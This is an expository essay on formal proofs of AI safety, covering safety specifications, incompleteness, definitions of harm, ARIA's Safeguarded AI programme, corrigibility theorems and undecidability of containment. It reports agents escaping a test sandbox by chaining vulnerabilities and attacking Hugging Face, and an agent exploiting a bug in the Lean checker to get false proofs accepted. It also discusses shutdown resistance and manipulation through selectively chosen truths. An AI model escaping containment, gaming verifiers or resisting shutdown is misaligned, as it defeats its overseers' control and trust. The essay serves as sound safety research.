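# Formal Foundations and Provable Guarantees for AI Safety

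## What is a proof that a system is safe?

A safety proof is a mathematical proof that a system, as its designers have described it, never does some particular bad thing. The practice comes from computer science, where Robert Floyd published a method in 1967 for proving that if a program stops, its result is correct. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) extended the method to programs in which several processes run at once. These processes can interleave their steps in too many ways to test them all, and Lamport expected any such program to contain subtle errors unless it had been proved correct.

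Some researchers now want proofs of this sort for AI. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who are among the most ambitious, argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only route to advanced AI that people can be certain of controlling. They also distinguish a world in which powerful AI happens to turn out safe from one in which people have very strong grounds for confidence that it is, a distinction one can accept even while doubting their claim about proof. A proof is supposed to rule out the possibility that a system's clean record is due to luck, and how far it does so depends on exactly what has been proved and from which assumptions.

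### Theories, proofs and checkers

A formal proof belongs to a theory, which consists of a fixed list of axioms (statements accepted without proof) and rules for deriving further statements from them. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* includes a requirement that is very important for safety: a program must be able to determine whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. The list of axioms can be infinite, as it is in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, where a program can identify each axiom by its form. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is far stronger than Peano arithmetic and suffices for all ordinary mathematics.

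A program called a proof checker can therefore read any text and decide whether it is a proof. Checking a proof takes little computation, but finding one is harder because the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python program that can check any ZFC proof written in Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs. Much of the appeal for AI is that a person with a good checker does not need to trust, or even understand, the machine that found the proof.

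A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that every program is safe and that every program is unsafe. A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because a consistent theory can still prove some false statements. A proof checker is also called sound if it accepts only real proofs in its theory. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, warn against confusing the two kinds of soundness, because neither implies the other. A sound checker can implement a theory that proves something false, and a buggy checker for a sound theory can accept an invalid proof.

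### What counts as a safety property

Before anyone can prove that a system is safe, someone has to write a specification, the mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. Lamport divided such requirements into safety properties, on which something bad never happens, and liveness properties, on which something good eventually does. The exact definitions came later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever). A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A property P is then a safety property if, for every run σ,

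σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β (σᵢβ ∉ P)

where σᵢ is the first i states of the run and β is any infinite continuation. In words: if a run breaks the rule, it does so by some identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. One of their examples is a queue that serves requests in order of arrival. The bad thing is serving a request before an earlier one, and once that has happened no later good conduct undoes it. "The agent never gets out of its sandbox", the closed environment in which developers run untrusted software, has the same shape.

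A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning of a run, so no finite record can refute it. "The program eventually answers every request" is an example, since a user who has waited a year may still get an answer. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The technical sense of "safety" is therefore narrower than the everyday one. A machine that does nothing satisfies the specification that it never escapes. Some requirements that most people would consider part of AI safety are liveness properties, such as "The system eventually obeys a shutdown command", because no finite log is enough to establish a violation. With a ten-second deadline, this requirement becomes a safety property, because a log of the ten seconds after the command is enough to establish that the system did not obey in time.

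### One exploit against any number of tests

Kang and Kim put the matter in terms of a check that a program can carry out. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, when it runs on input x for s steps, has done the forbidden thing. Anyone can settle a single case by running P for s steps and looking. The safety of P is the claim that every case comes out clean:

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

Logicians call this a Π1 statement, a claim that every case passes a check a program can carry out. The opposite claim, that P is unsafe, is ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s), a Σ1 statement: some case passes such a check. (The letters come from an older notation that wrote "there is" as a sum and "for all" as a product, and the 1 records a single block of quantifiers.)

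An attacker needs only one input that works, and anybody can confirm it by running it. The defender's claim covers every input and every number of steps, but each passed test checks only one case. Edsger Dijkstra wrote of ordinary software in 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. Kang and Kim describe a more recent case. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

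Real computers are finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking every state it could reach would be a proof. Kang and Kim accept this but reply that it doesn't help in practice, because n is in the billions. That seems right for whole systems, though not for every small component. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) gives a different reason for reasoning about infinitely many states, which is that it is simpler. Schools teach arithmetic with infinitely many integers because using a finite set would make the subject harder.

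The claim "this statement has a proof" is Σ1, like the claim that an exploit exists, so a single proof is enough to confirm it. A defender looking for a safety proof is therefore also searching for one finite object, which would cover every case if found.

### A counter that never reaches 7

A toy example shows how this is possible. A counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, and the bad event is the counter reaching 7. If xₙ is its value after n steps, then x₀ = 0 and xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + 2. The safety claim is that xₙ ≠ 7 for every n.

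Suppose a tester runs the first thousand steps and the log shows 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, and so on up to 2000. Most people would correctly conclude that the counter never reaches 7, but the log alone doesn't justify that conclusion. A program that adds 2 for a thousand steps and then sets the counter to 7 would produce the same log. The two programs differ in their rule for the next step, and a proof is based on that rule.

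The proof uses an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the bad event. Here the invariant is that the counter is even, meaning it equals 2k for some whole number k.

- At the start the value is 0 = 2 × 0, which is even.
- If the value before a step is 2k, the value after it is 2k + 2 = 2(k + 1), which is again even.
- The number 7 is 2 × 3 + 1, which is odd, so a counter with an even value is not at 7.

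The induction axiom of Peano arithmetic completes the proof. It states that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. Applying it to "the counter is even after n steps" proves the claim for all n without running the program. For the trick program, the argument fails at the second check, as it should, because 2000 is even and the next value is 7.

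The property we want to prove, "the counter is not 7", can't itself serve as the invariant. It holds at the start and excludes the bad event, but it fails the second check because 5 has the property and 5 + 2 does not. The counter never reaches 5, but the check covers every state that has the property, whether or not the program can reach it. This is what Lamport means by calling an invariant inductive. The prover has to find a stronger property that each step preserves, such as "the counter is even" or "the counter is at 0, 2, 4 or 6, or above 7". For a real program, finding such a property can take most of the effort, and in Lamport's view nobody understands why an algorithm is correct without knowing its inductive invariant.

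The same pattern works for less trivial systems. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them while another takes messages out, and the claim is that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. He attached a condition to each point in each process and checked that every step leads from a true condition to a true one. Because there are two processes, he also had to show that no step by one falsifies a condition that the other depends on. The method also covers other safety properties, because adding suitable extra variables to a program can turn any safety property into a claim that some formula is invariant.

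### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about what theories can prove. They apply to any theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, which includes every theory people use for serious safety proofs.

By the first incompleteness theorem, if such a theory is consistent, there are statements in its language that it neither proves nor refutes. Gödel's proof is constructive, giving a mechanical way to write down such a statement from a description of the theory. The statement has Π1 form, the same form as a safety claim, and it is true if the theory is consistent.

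The second incompleteness theorem: if such a theory is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. Here too the unprovable statement is Π1, since the consistency of a theory is the claim that no text is a proof of a contradiction in it. (A later theorem of Martin Löb's extends this limit to what a theory can prove about the truth of its own theorems.)

The first incompleteness theorem concerns provability in one given theory. A statement that one theory fails to prove is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misunderstanding to read the theorem, as people often do, as showing that some truths are beyond all proof. But proving a truth of arithmetic that ZFC does not prove requires methods beyond ordinary mathematics, and mathematicians today would not regard such a proof as conclusive. The incompleteness theorems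 also don't apply to every theory. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement in its language. One of those statements is "No number added to itself gives 7", which is the central claim in the example of the counter.

### Independent and undecidable

The word "undecidable" has two meanings, and mixing them up causes much confusion about AI safety proofs. Poonen (2012) separates them in the survey *Undecidable problems*. A single statement is undecidable in a theory, or independent of it, if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. For example, the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. An undecidable problem is a family of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers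 correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops.

A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody can tell which. The safety of one particular AI system therefore cannot be undecidable in this sense. The statement that the system is safe might be independent of ZFC, but that is a claim about ZFC and that one system, and it needs its own argument.

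The two notions are connected. Suppose a theory can express every question in an undecidable family and never proves a wrong answer to any of them. If the theory settled every question, a program could decide the family by listing the theorems until the answer to a given question appeared. So some of the questions are independent of the theory. Poonen notes that there must be infinitely many, because a program could store the answers to finitely many exceptions in a table.

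The converse is false, since a decidable family can contain an independent statement. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example from quantum physics. The system is a square grid of quantum particles in which each neighbouring pair has an interaction with some lowest possible energy. It is frustration-free if, for every grid size, some state of the whole grid puts all the interactions at their lowest energy at once. This is again a claim about infinitely many cases that a single failing size would refute. Let d be the number of basic states available to each particle. Shiraishi proves that for each d there is a cutoff size such that any system that meets this condition at the cutoff meets it at all sizes. So for each d, some program decides every case by testing only the grid of the cutoff size.

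Yet Shiraishi also constructs a particular system that is frustration-free if ZFC is consistent, but that ZFC cannot prove to be frustration-free. The system encodes a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and the system is frustration-free exactly when the search never ends. A proof in ZFC that it is frustration-free would therefore prove ZFC's consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The results are compatible because no program computes the cutoff for every d. For the d of the constructed system, ZFC proves that a cutoff exists but cannot prove that any particular number is one. So a correct decision program exists, but no one can prove in ZFC which program it is.

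### What every safety proof depends on

Suppose that a proof of safety exists and a checker has accepted it. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must still hold before anyone may conclude that the deployed system is safe:

1. The proof checker is sound.
2. The theory is consistent.
3. The definitions mean what their authors intended.
4. The mathematical model matches the deployed system.

The proof establishes none of them, and all four apply even to the counter. If the checker has a bug, it might have accepted a flawed argument. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem holds only if the checker and the theory are sound. A capable AI might well look for a flaw in the checker instead of a proof. Kang and Kim cite a case in which an OpenAI agent exploited a bug in Lean, a widely used checker, to get "proofs" of a false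 statement accepted.

If the theory were inconsistent, it would prove both that the counter avoids 7 and that it reaches 7. Kang and Kim require only that the theory be consistent, not that it be sound, because if it proved a false Π1 statement, it could also prove the failing case and would therefore be inconsistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, the theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can, but then we have to ask whether the stronger theory is consistent. Kang and Kim still think proofs are worth having, and they seem to be right. Instead of relying on a new Π1 claim for each program, supported only by tests, we rely for all of them on the consistency of one theory that logicians have studied for a century.

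The definitions are a different kind of problem, because no calculation can check whether a formula matches what its writer intended. The engineer who wrote "the counter never reaches 7" may have meant that it must stay below 7. The theorem is still true and the proof is still correct, but the counter is at 8 at the fourth step. Kang and Kim suggest that definitions, like the checker and the theory, can be shared from one proof to the next. This is plausible for the definition of a prime number, but it seems too optimistic for a definition of "escape" written for one particular sandbox, which people will have to re-examine for each new design.

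Whether the model matches the system is an empirical question. In the model, the counter changes only by adding 2. In a physical memory chip, a stray particle can flip a bit, turning 6 (110 in binary) into 7 (111). On Kang and Kim's reading, the sandbox of July 2026 failed because of a mismatch of this kind. Its tests treated the package registry, the service that supplies software components, only as a channel for fetching packages. The deployed registry could also be made to send requests to other servers, and a correct proof about a registry that only fetched packages would not have covered that. Pure mathematics has no counterpart to this condition, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't have to match a deployed system that an adversary can probe.

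## Can safety be written as a formal statement?

The counter's specification was one short formula, xₙ ≠ 7, and even that could differ from what the engineer intended. Requirements for AI systems are harder to write down, partly because they come in several mathematical forms. Some restrict each run separately. Others compare runs, limit a probability or refer to what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

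### Runs, pairs of runs and probabilities

The simplest specification forbids certain states in every run:

∀ runs s₀s₁s₂… ∀i (sᵢ ∉ Bad)

For a delivery drone, Bad could be the set of all positions outside its permitted airspace. Engineers routinely write such specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of guarantees that a controller keeps a robot or drone inside a safe region.

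Secrecy can't be written as a rule about single runs. Suppose an AI assistant reads a secret bit h, which is 0 or 1, and then prints a public bit that must reveal nothing about h. A program that always prints 0 leaks nothing, so the rule has to permit printing 0 whether h is 0 or 1. A program that always prints 1 also leaks nothing, so the rule has to permit printing 1 in both cases. The rule then permits every possible run, including the runs of a program that prints h itself.

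Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on the whole set of a program's runs. The secrecy requirement, known as non-interference, is a hyperproperty. For a deterministic program it is

∀σ ∀τ (in(σ) = in(τ) ⇒ out(σ) = out(τ))

where σ and τ are runs, and "in" and "out" are their public inputs and outputs. In words: if two runs have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets were. A single run can't refute this, but two runs can. That also suggests a way to prove it, which is to run two copies of the program side by side with different secrets. "The two public outputs never differ" is then an ordinary safety property of the pair.

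Rules without exceptions are often too strict for the physical world, where a gust of wind can push any drone off course. Engineers then limit a probability instead:

P(harm within T steps) ≤ ε

Suppose a car has two sensors, and each misses an obstacle once in a thousand encounters. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters, so the car meets a limit of ε = 10⁻⁶ per encounter. If fog blinds both at once, the failures aren't independent and the calculation doesn't hold. The time limit T also matters because small risks accumulate. If the risk of failure is one in a thousand per step, the chance of getting through a thousand steps without a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. We can't use mathematics to decide which ε is acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave that to collective deliberation.

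### Defining harm

The formula P(harm) ≤ ε is only as precise as the word "harm". For a drone, a collision with a person may be a good enough stand-in. Philosophers have often tried to define harm in general, with poor results. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. The paper still calls for a formal definition, because autonomous systems lack the informal understanding of harm that guides people.

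Their definition uses a causal model, which lists variables and gives equations that determine their values. Anyone can set one variable by hand and recalculate the rest to find out what would have happened. One variable is the outcome, and each outcome o has a utility u(o), a number for how good it is for the person concerned. The model also has a default utility d, which is roughly what the person could normally expect. If a system does x and the outcome is o, it has harmed the person when two conditions hold:

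- u(o) < d;
- for some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The usual test for causation is whether o would not have occurred under x′. Beckers and colleagues describe a case that this test gets wrong. A military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when nearby rebels are about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died even without the bombing, so by the usual test the drone did not cause their deaths. The improved test lets us hold other variables at their actual values. In this case, the rebels did not actually kill the refugees. If we hold that fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees survive, so the bombing was a cause.

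In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three measure the amount of harm as the largest value, over the alternatives, of

min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)

or as zero if that is negative. Where a 20% tip is customary, they set d = 0.2. If a diner tips 10% and could have tipped 30%, the harm to the waiter is min(0.2, 0.3) − 0.1 = 0.1. If the diner tips 20%, there is no harm.

Applying the definition requires choosing a model and a default utility d. In one of the paper's examples, an autonomous car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, has 10 seconds to take over after an alert. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob less badly than the collision would have. Suppose the utilities are 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision, with d = 1. If Bob would have reacted too late, every alternative ends in the collision, so the car did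 not harm him. If he is right that he would have swerved and escaped, alerting him would have been better, so the car did harm him. If d is instead set to 0.5, because nobody in that position can expect to escape unhurt, the car did not harm him in either case.

Beckers and colleagues regard this dependence on the default as an advantage. Suppose a diagnostic system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would probably have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. Under the definition, the two sides disagree about d. This makes their dispute clearer, but a proof that the system does no harm would hold only for one side's choice of d.

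A rival definition, from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), compares the outcome with what would have happened under a default action, whereas Beckers and colleagues compare it with a default level of utility. The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a doctor's treatment leaves a patient with a utility of 0.9, when the standard treatment would have led to 1. The doctor has done harm of 0.1 if the standard treatment is the default action, but no harm if the default utility is 0.8.

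### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its environment. The specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. (They use "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements of any form, and not in Alpern and Schneider's technical sense.)

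Without a world model, a specification can refer only to a system's inputs and outputs. That is enough to express "never print this DNA sequence", but not "never give advice that leads to an injury", which depends on what people do with the advice. Whether a world model fits reality is a separate, empirical question.

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

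| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, with tests against human-made ones | Ordinary language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | Standard set of tests |
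| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Tests with randomised content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logical formulas in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs only |
| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, with access to internal states |
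| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | The same coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
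| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The proof about the counter is at level 3 for its specification and level 10 for its verifier. A chatbot checked only with human raters and ad hoc tests is at level 1 on both scales. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above.

Getting from level 3 to level 6 on the specification scale is much harder than it looks from the numbers, as the paper's sample applications show. The specification for translating a program from C to Rust is that the two programs are equivalent and that the new one has no vulnerabilities of certain kinds. A programmer could start formalising that today. The specification for household robots includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the one for an AI that designs geoengineering schemes includes the health of the ecosystem, but the paper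 gives no formula for either.

Developers can replace a difficult concept with something they can measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this runs into Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A proxy may match our judgements of harm in normal situations but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it. For example, if a chatbot's specification is that few users complain, the chatbot can meet it by giving good advice or by discouraging complaints.

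Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. Different reward functions, which score outcomes by how much a person wants them, can fit even infinite data equally well. A driver who always takes the motorway may want to save time or may dislike traffic lights, and a system that infers the wrong reason will choose badly when the motorway is slow.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest specifications that are stricter than safety requires, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. These may be easier to state, but a system that meets them may not be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification be fully satisfiable, which rules out goals such as "make people as happy as possible". A system that has fully met such a specification gains nothing by optimising further.

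### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, has backed this approach with £59 million. Dalrymple was the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme, which has been running since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

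ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list includes 22 theory projects. Together they are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. In 2025, nine more teams received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

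In late 2025 ARIA changed the plan and stopped an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning side of the programme, even though applications were still open. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. The revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, adds a political reason for the change: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser.

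The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents produce both software and proofs about it. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* currently announces eight projects that share £22 million, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. A further call offers £2.5–3.5 million to each team that builds a security product. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives its closing date as 31 October 2026. AI will verify the products, and a separate team will attack them.

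ARIA has reported only early results so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved, while the main toolkit is still under construction. The programme has more than a year to run, so it would be unfair to judge the framework by these results. But the programme's move into cybersecurity also takes it towards requirements that people already know how to specify. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall, which must let no unauthorised packet through, and that requirement is a rule about single runs.

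The thesis has not given up on harder specifications. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which one could write as

P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

This still requires a definition of harm and a model of what would happen if the system did nothing. Ammann expects AI to take over the search for proofs, leaving specifications and assumptions as the main things people have to trust. The programme is therefore also funding work on how people can audit specifications, and is interested in how the people affected could decide which risks are acceptable.

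### Corrigibility as a theorem

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is attractive to formalise because doing so seems not to require a theory of everything people value. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proves that an added safety layer keeps an agent corrigible in a large set of "non-hostile" model universes. In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the layer.

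*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from five criteria for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't stop people from pressing it, and doesn't try to get it pressed. Any agents it builds also respect shutdown. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Nayebi first shows that an agent that maximises a single reward can't be relied on to meet all five. In his model, shutdown yields a reward of zero forever, so the agent resists it whenever carrying on promises more than zero. He therefore splits the agent's utility into five parts and gives them different weights:

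U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0

The setting is a game with one round. The agent, which may see only part of the situation, sends a message to a human. It then acts at once and disables the off-switch, or proposes an action and waits for the human to approve it or switch the agent off, or switches itself off. The five parts are:

- U₁, deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
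- U₂, access to the switch: minus the change in the agent's estimate of the probability that the off-switch works.
- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution: minus the average change in a set of other measures that the designer chooses, such as whether the power supply is intact.
- U₅, the task: how useful the result is, between −B and B.

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch alone, does not lie, keeps its impact to the minimum and pursues the task only within those limits. For example, with B = 1 and weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, an agent that waits gets 7 for deference and can lose at most 4 for lying, 3 for impact and 1 on the task, so its total is at least −1. An agent that acts at once loses 7 and can gain at most 4 for honesty and 1 on the task, so its total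 is at most −2, which makes waiting better whatever else happens.

The proof is valid, but U₁ rewards the agent for waiting, so it isn't surprising that the agent waits. It is harder to tell how much of corrigibility the five formulas capture.

These criteria don't capture whether the agent does any good. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent meets all the single-round criteria, but the result is still bad because the human approves everything and the proposed action is worse than shutting down. To prove that people benefit on average, he has to assume that shutdown is not harmful on average and that a vigilant overseer switches the agent off whenever the action's expected result is worse than shutdown's.

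They also do not fully cover honesty. An agent that sends no message counts as truthful, and Nayebi points out that a true message can omit crucial information. He relies on U₄ to limit the damage, but U₄ registers only changes in the measures the designer chose. Among the true messages that pass this test, the optimal agent sends the one with the highest expected task utility, given how the human will respond. It could therefore win approval by choosing which truths to mention, which many people would call manipulation.

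The results for many rounds are weaker. There Nayebi allows for errors, since a real system would learn its five parts from data. The theorem requires the error in the combined reward to be small on every possible history, whereas tests usually measure an average. The limit on the probability of failure over T rounds also contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next round's reward relative to this one's. Choosing suitable weights makes the proof work only if γ is below ⅓ at best. Above that, the designer has to clip the rewards. With γ = 0.3 and only ten rounds, the factor is about 73,000, so even tiny errors can make the limit useless. The result on human benefit over many rounds is weaker still. Nayebi notes that its condition has content only if the task utility in every safe round is at least B. Since B is also the maximum, the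 condition then allows no error at all.

Nayebi describes the remaining work as an ordinary machine learning problem, estimating the five quantities accurately, which seems too optimistic. For truthfulness, he suggests tests of factual accuracy, but a system could score perfectly on those while misleading people by omission.

### How much has to be specified?

Many useful guarantees don't require a definition of harm or corrigibility, and this is the best argument for going ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues take several examples from Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems*: a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places or that their owners can switch off remotely. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, "the car does not hit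 anyone" is a statement about positions and speeds, whereas nobody knows how to write down what it means for a neural network to recognise pedestrians correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should optimise, so the difficulty isn't unique to proofs. That is fair, but people tend to trust a proof more than a training method, so a mistake in the proof's specification can do more damage. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict.

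Critics can reply that partial specifications exclude only the dangers someone has thought to write down. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list can still make a new pathogen that isn't on it. To prevent that, the specification would have to cover every sequence that could cause disease, which requires a model of biology. Safety is even harder to specify for a general-purpose assistant, because it can do damage through almost anything it tells people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" has vague boundaries and that a robust ban on harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. A ban on advice that the system believes to be harmful would avoid this, but it would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs.

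One could also collect many rival definitions of harm and permit only actions that are harmless under all of them. But each added definition can only shrink the set of permitted actions, and with enough definitions the system may be unable to do anything useful.

Bradley's complaint about harm is a serious objection to promising a proof that a general-purpose assistant is safe, but not to a proof about a list of DNA sequences or a login screen. The formal definitions of harm have not yet answered it, because people who disagree about harm will also disagree about the default those definitions use.

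Computer scientists have accepted formal statements for access control, non-interference, the equivalence of two programs, and differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Engineers have them for staying inside a region and for keeping the probability of a collision below a limit, given a model of the surroundings. Harm and corrigibility have competing definitions, and truthfulness has a clear one only in simplified languages like Nayebi's, where every sentence is either true or false in each situation. Manipulation has no accepted definition, and neither does everything that people might want. A single requirement about shutdown can include a part that is easy to formalise, such as "the system stops within ten seconds of a shutdown command", and a part that is not, such as "the system does not manipulate people into withholding the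 command".

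## Does undecidability rule out proofs of safety?

Even if people agree on a safety specification, such as "the agent never gets out of its sandbox", no program can read the code of every AI system and always answer correctly whether the system is safe. This follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936. It doesn't follow that nobody can prove advanced AI safe, although several papers, most of them recent preprints without peer review, draw that conclusion. Some of their arguments also contain errors.

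### From halting to safety

Suppose a program H solved the halting problem, so that it correctly predicted whether any program stops on any input. We could then write a program D that reads the code of a program p and uses H to predict whether p stops when run on its own code. If H predicts that p stops, D runs forever, and if H predicts that p runs forever, D stops. When D runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and does not solve the halting problem. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. An author can always make the catalogue wrong by looking up her own book and doing the opposite of what it predicts.

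A perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is why there can't be one. Kang and Kim give the argument in a form that suits sandboxes. Let Q be any program that escapes. For each program e, which runs without input, build a new program Pₑ that does two things:

1. It simulates e, without letting e touch anything outside the simulation.
2. If the simulation ends, it runs Q.

If e halts, Pₑ goes on to run Q and escapes. If e runs forever, Pₑ never gets to Q, so it never escapes. Therefore

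Pₑ is unsafe ⇔ e halts.

Turning e into Pₑ takes a few lines of code. A program that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would sort Pₑ too, and from its answer we could read off whether e halts. No program can do that for every e. (Leaving out the input makes no difference, because a programmer can write any input into the code.)

The argument needs two assumptions. First, at least one program must violate the specification, because otherwise "safe" is always the right answer. Second, running a harmless computation first must neither violate the specification nor prevent a later violation. The rule "no escape in the first thousand steps" fails the second assumption, since a long simulation would use up the thousand steps. That rule is decidable, because a checker can run the program for a thousand steps on every input the program could read in that time.

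Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general theorem in 1953. Let φₚ be the function that program p computes, which is undefined on inputs where p never stops. Let S be a set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every p, whether φₚ belongs to S.

Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not its code or how it runs. For example, it doesn't cover whether the code has at most a hundred lines, which is easy to check. Two programs can also compute the same function even if only one opens a forbidden network connection along the way. This is why Kang and Kim use the direct argument for escapes instead of Rice's theorem. Melo and colleagues mistakenly count "ever reaches a certain internal state" among the properties that Rice's theorem covers, but this matters little because the direct argument usually works for such properties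 too.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies the halting argument to AI far more intelligent than people. The paper considers a function Harm(R, D) that would determine whether program R will harm humans when its input is D, the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), would block the run if it is harmful and allow it otherwise. The paper then defines a program that simulates any given machine and, if the machine halts, calls an operation named HarmHumans(). Harm would have to solve the halting problem to judge this program correctly, so neither Harm nor Control can exist.

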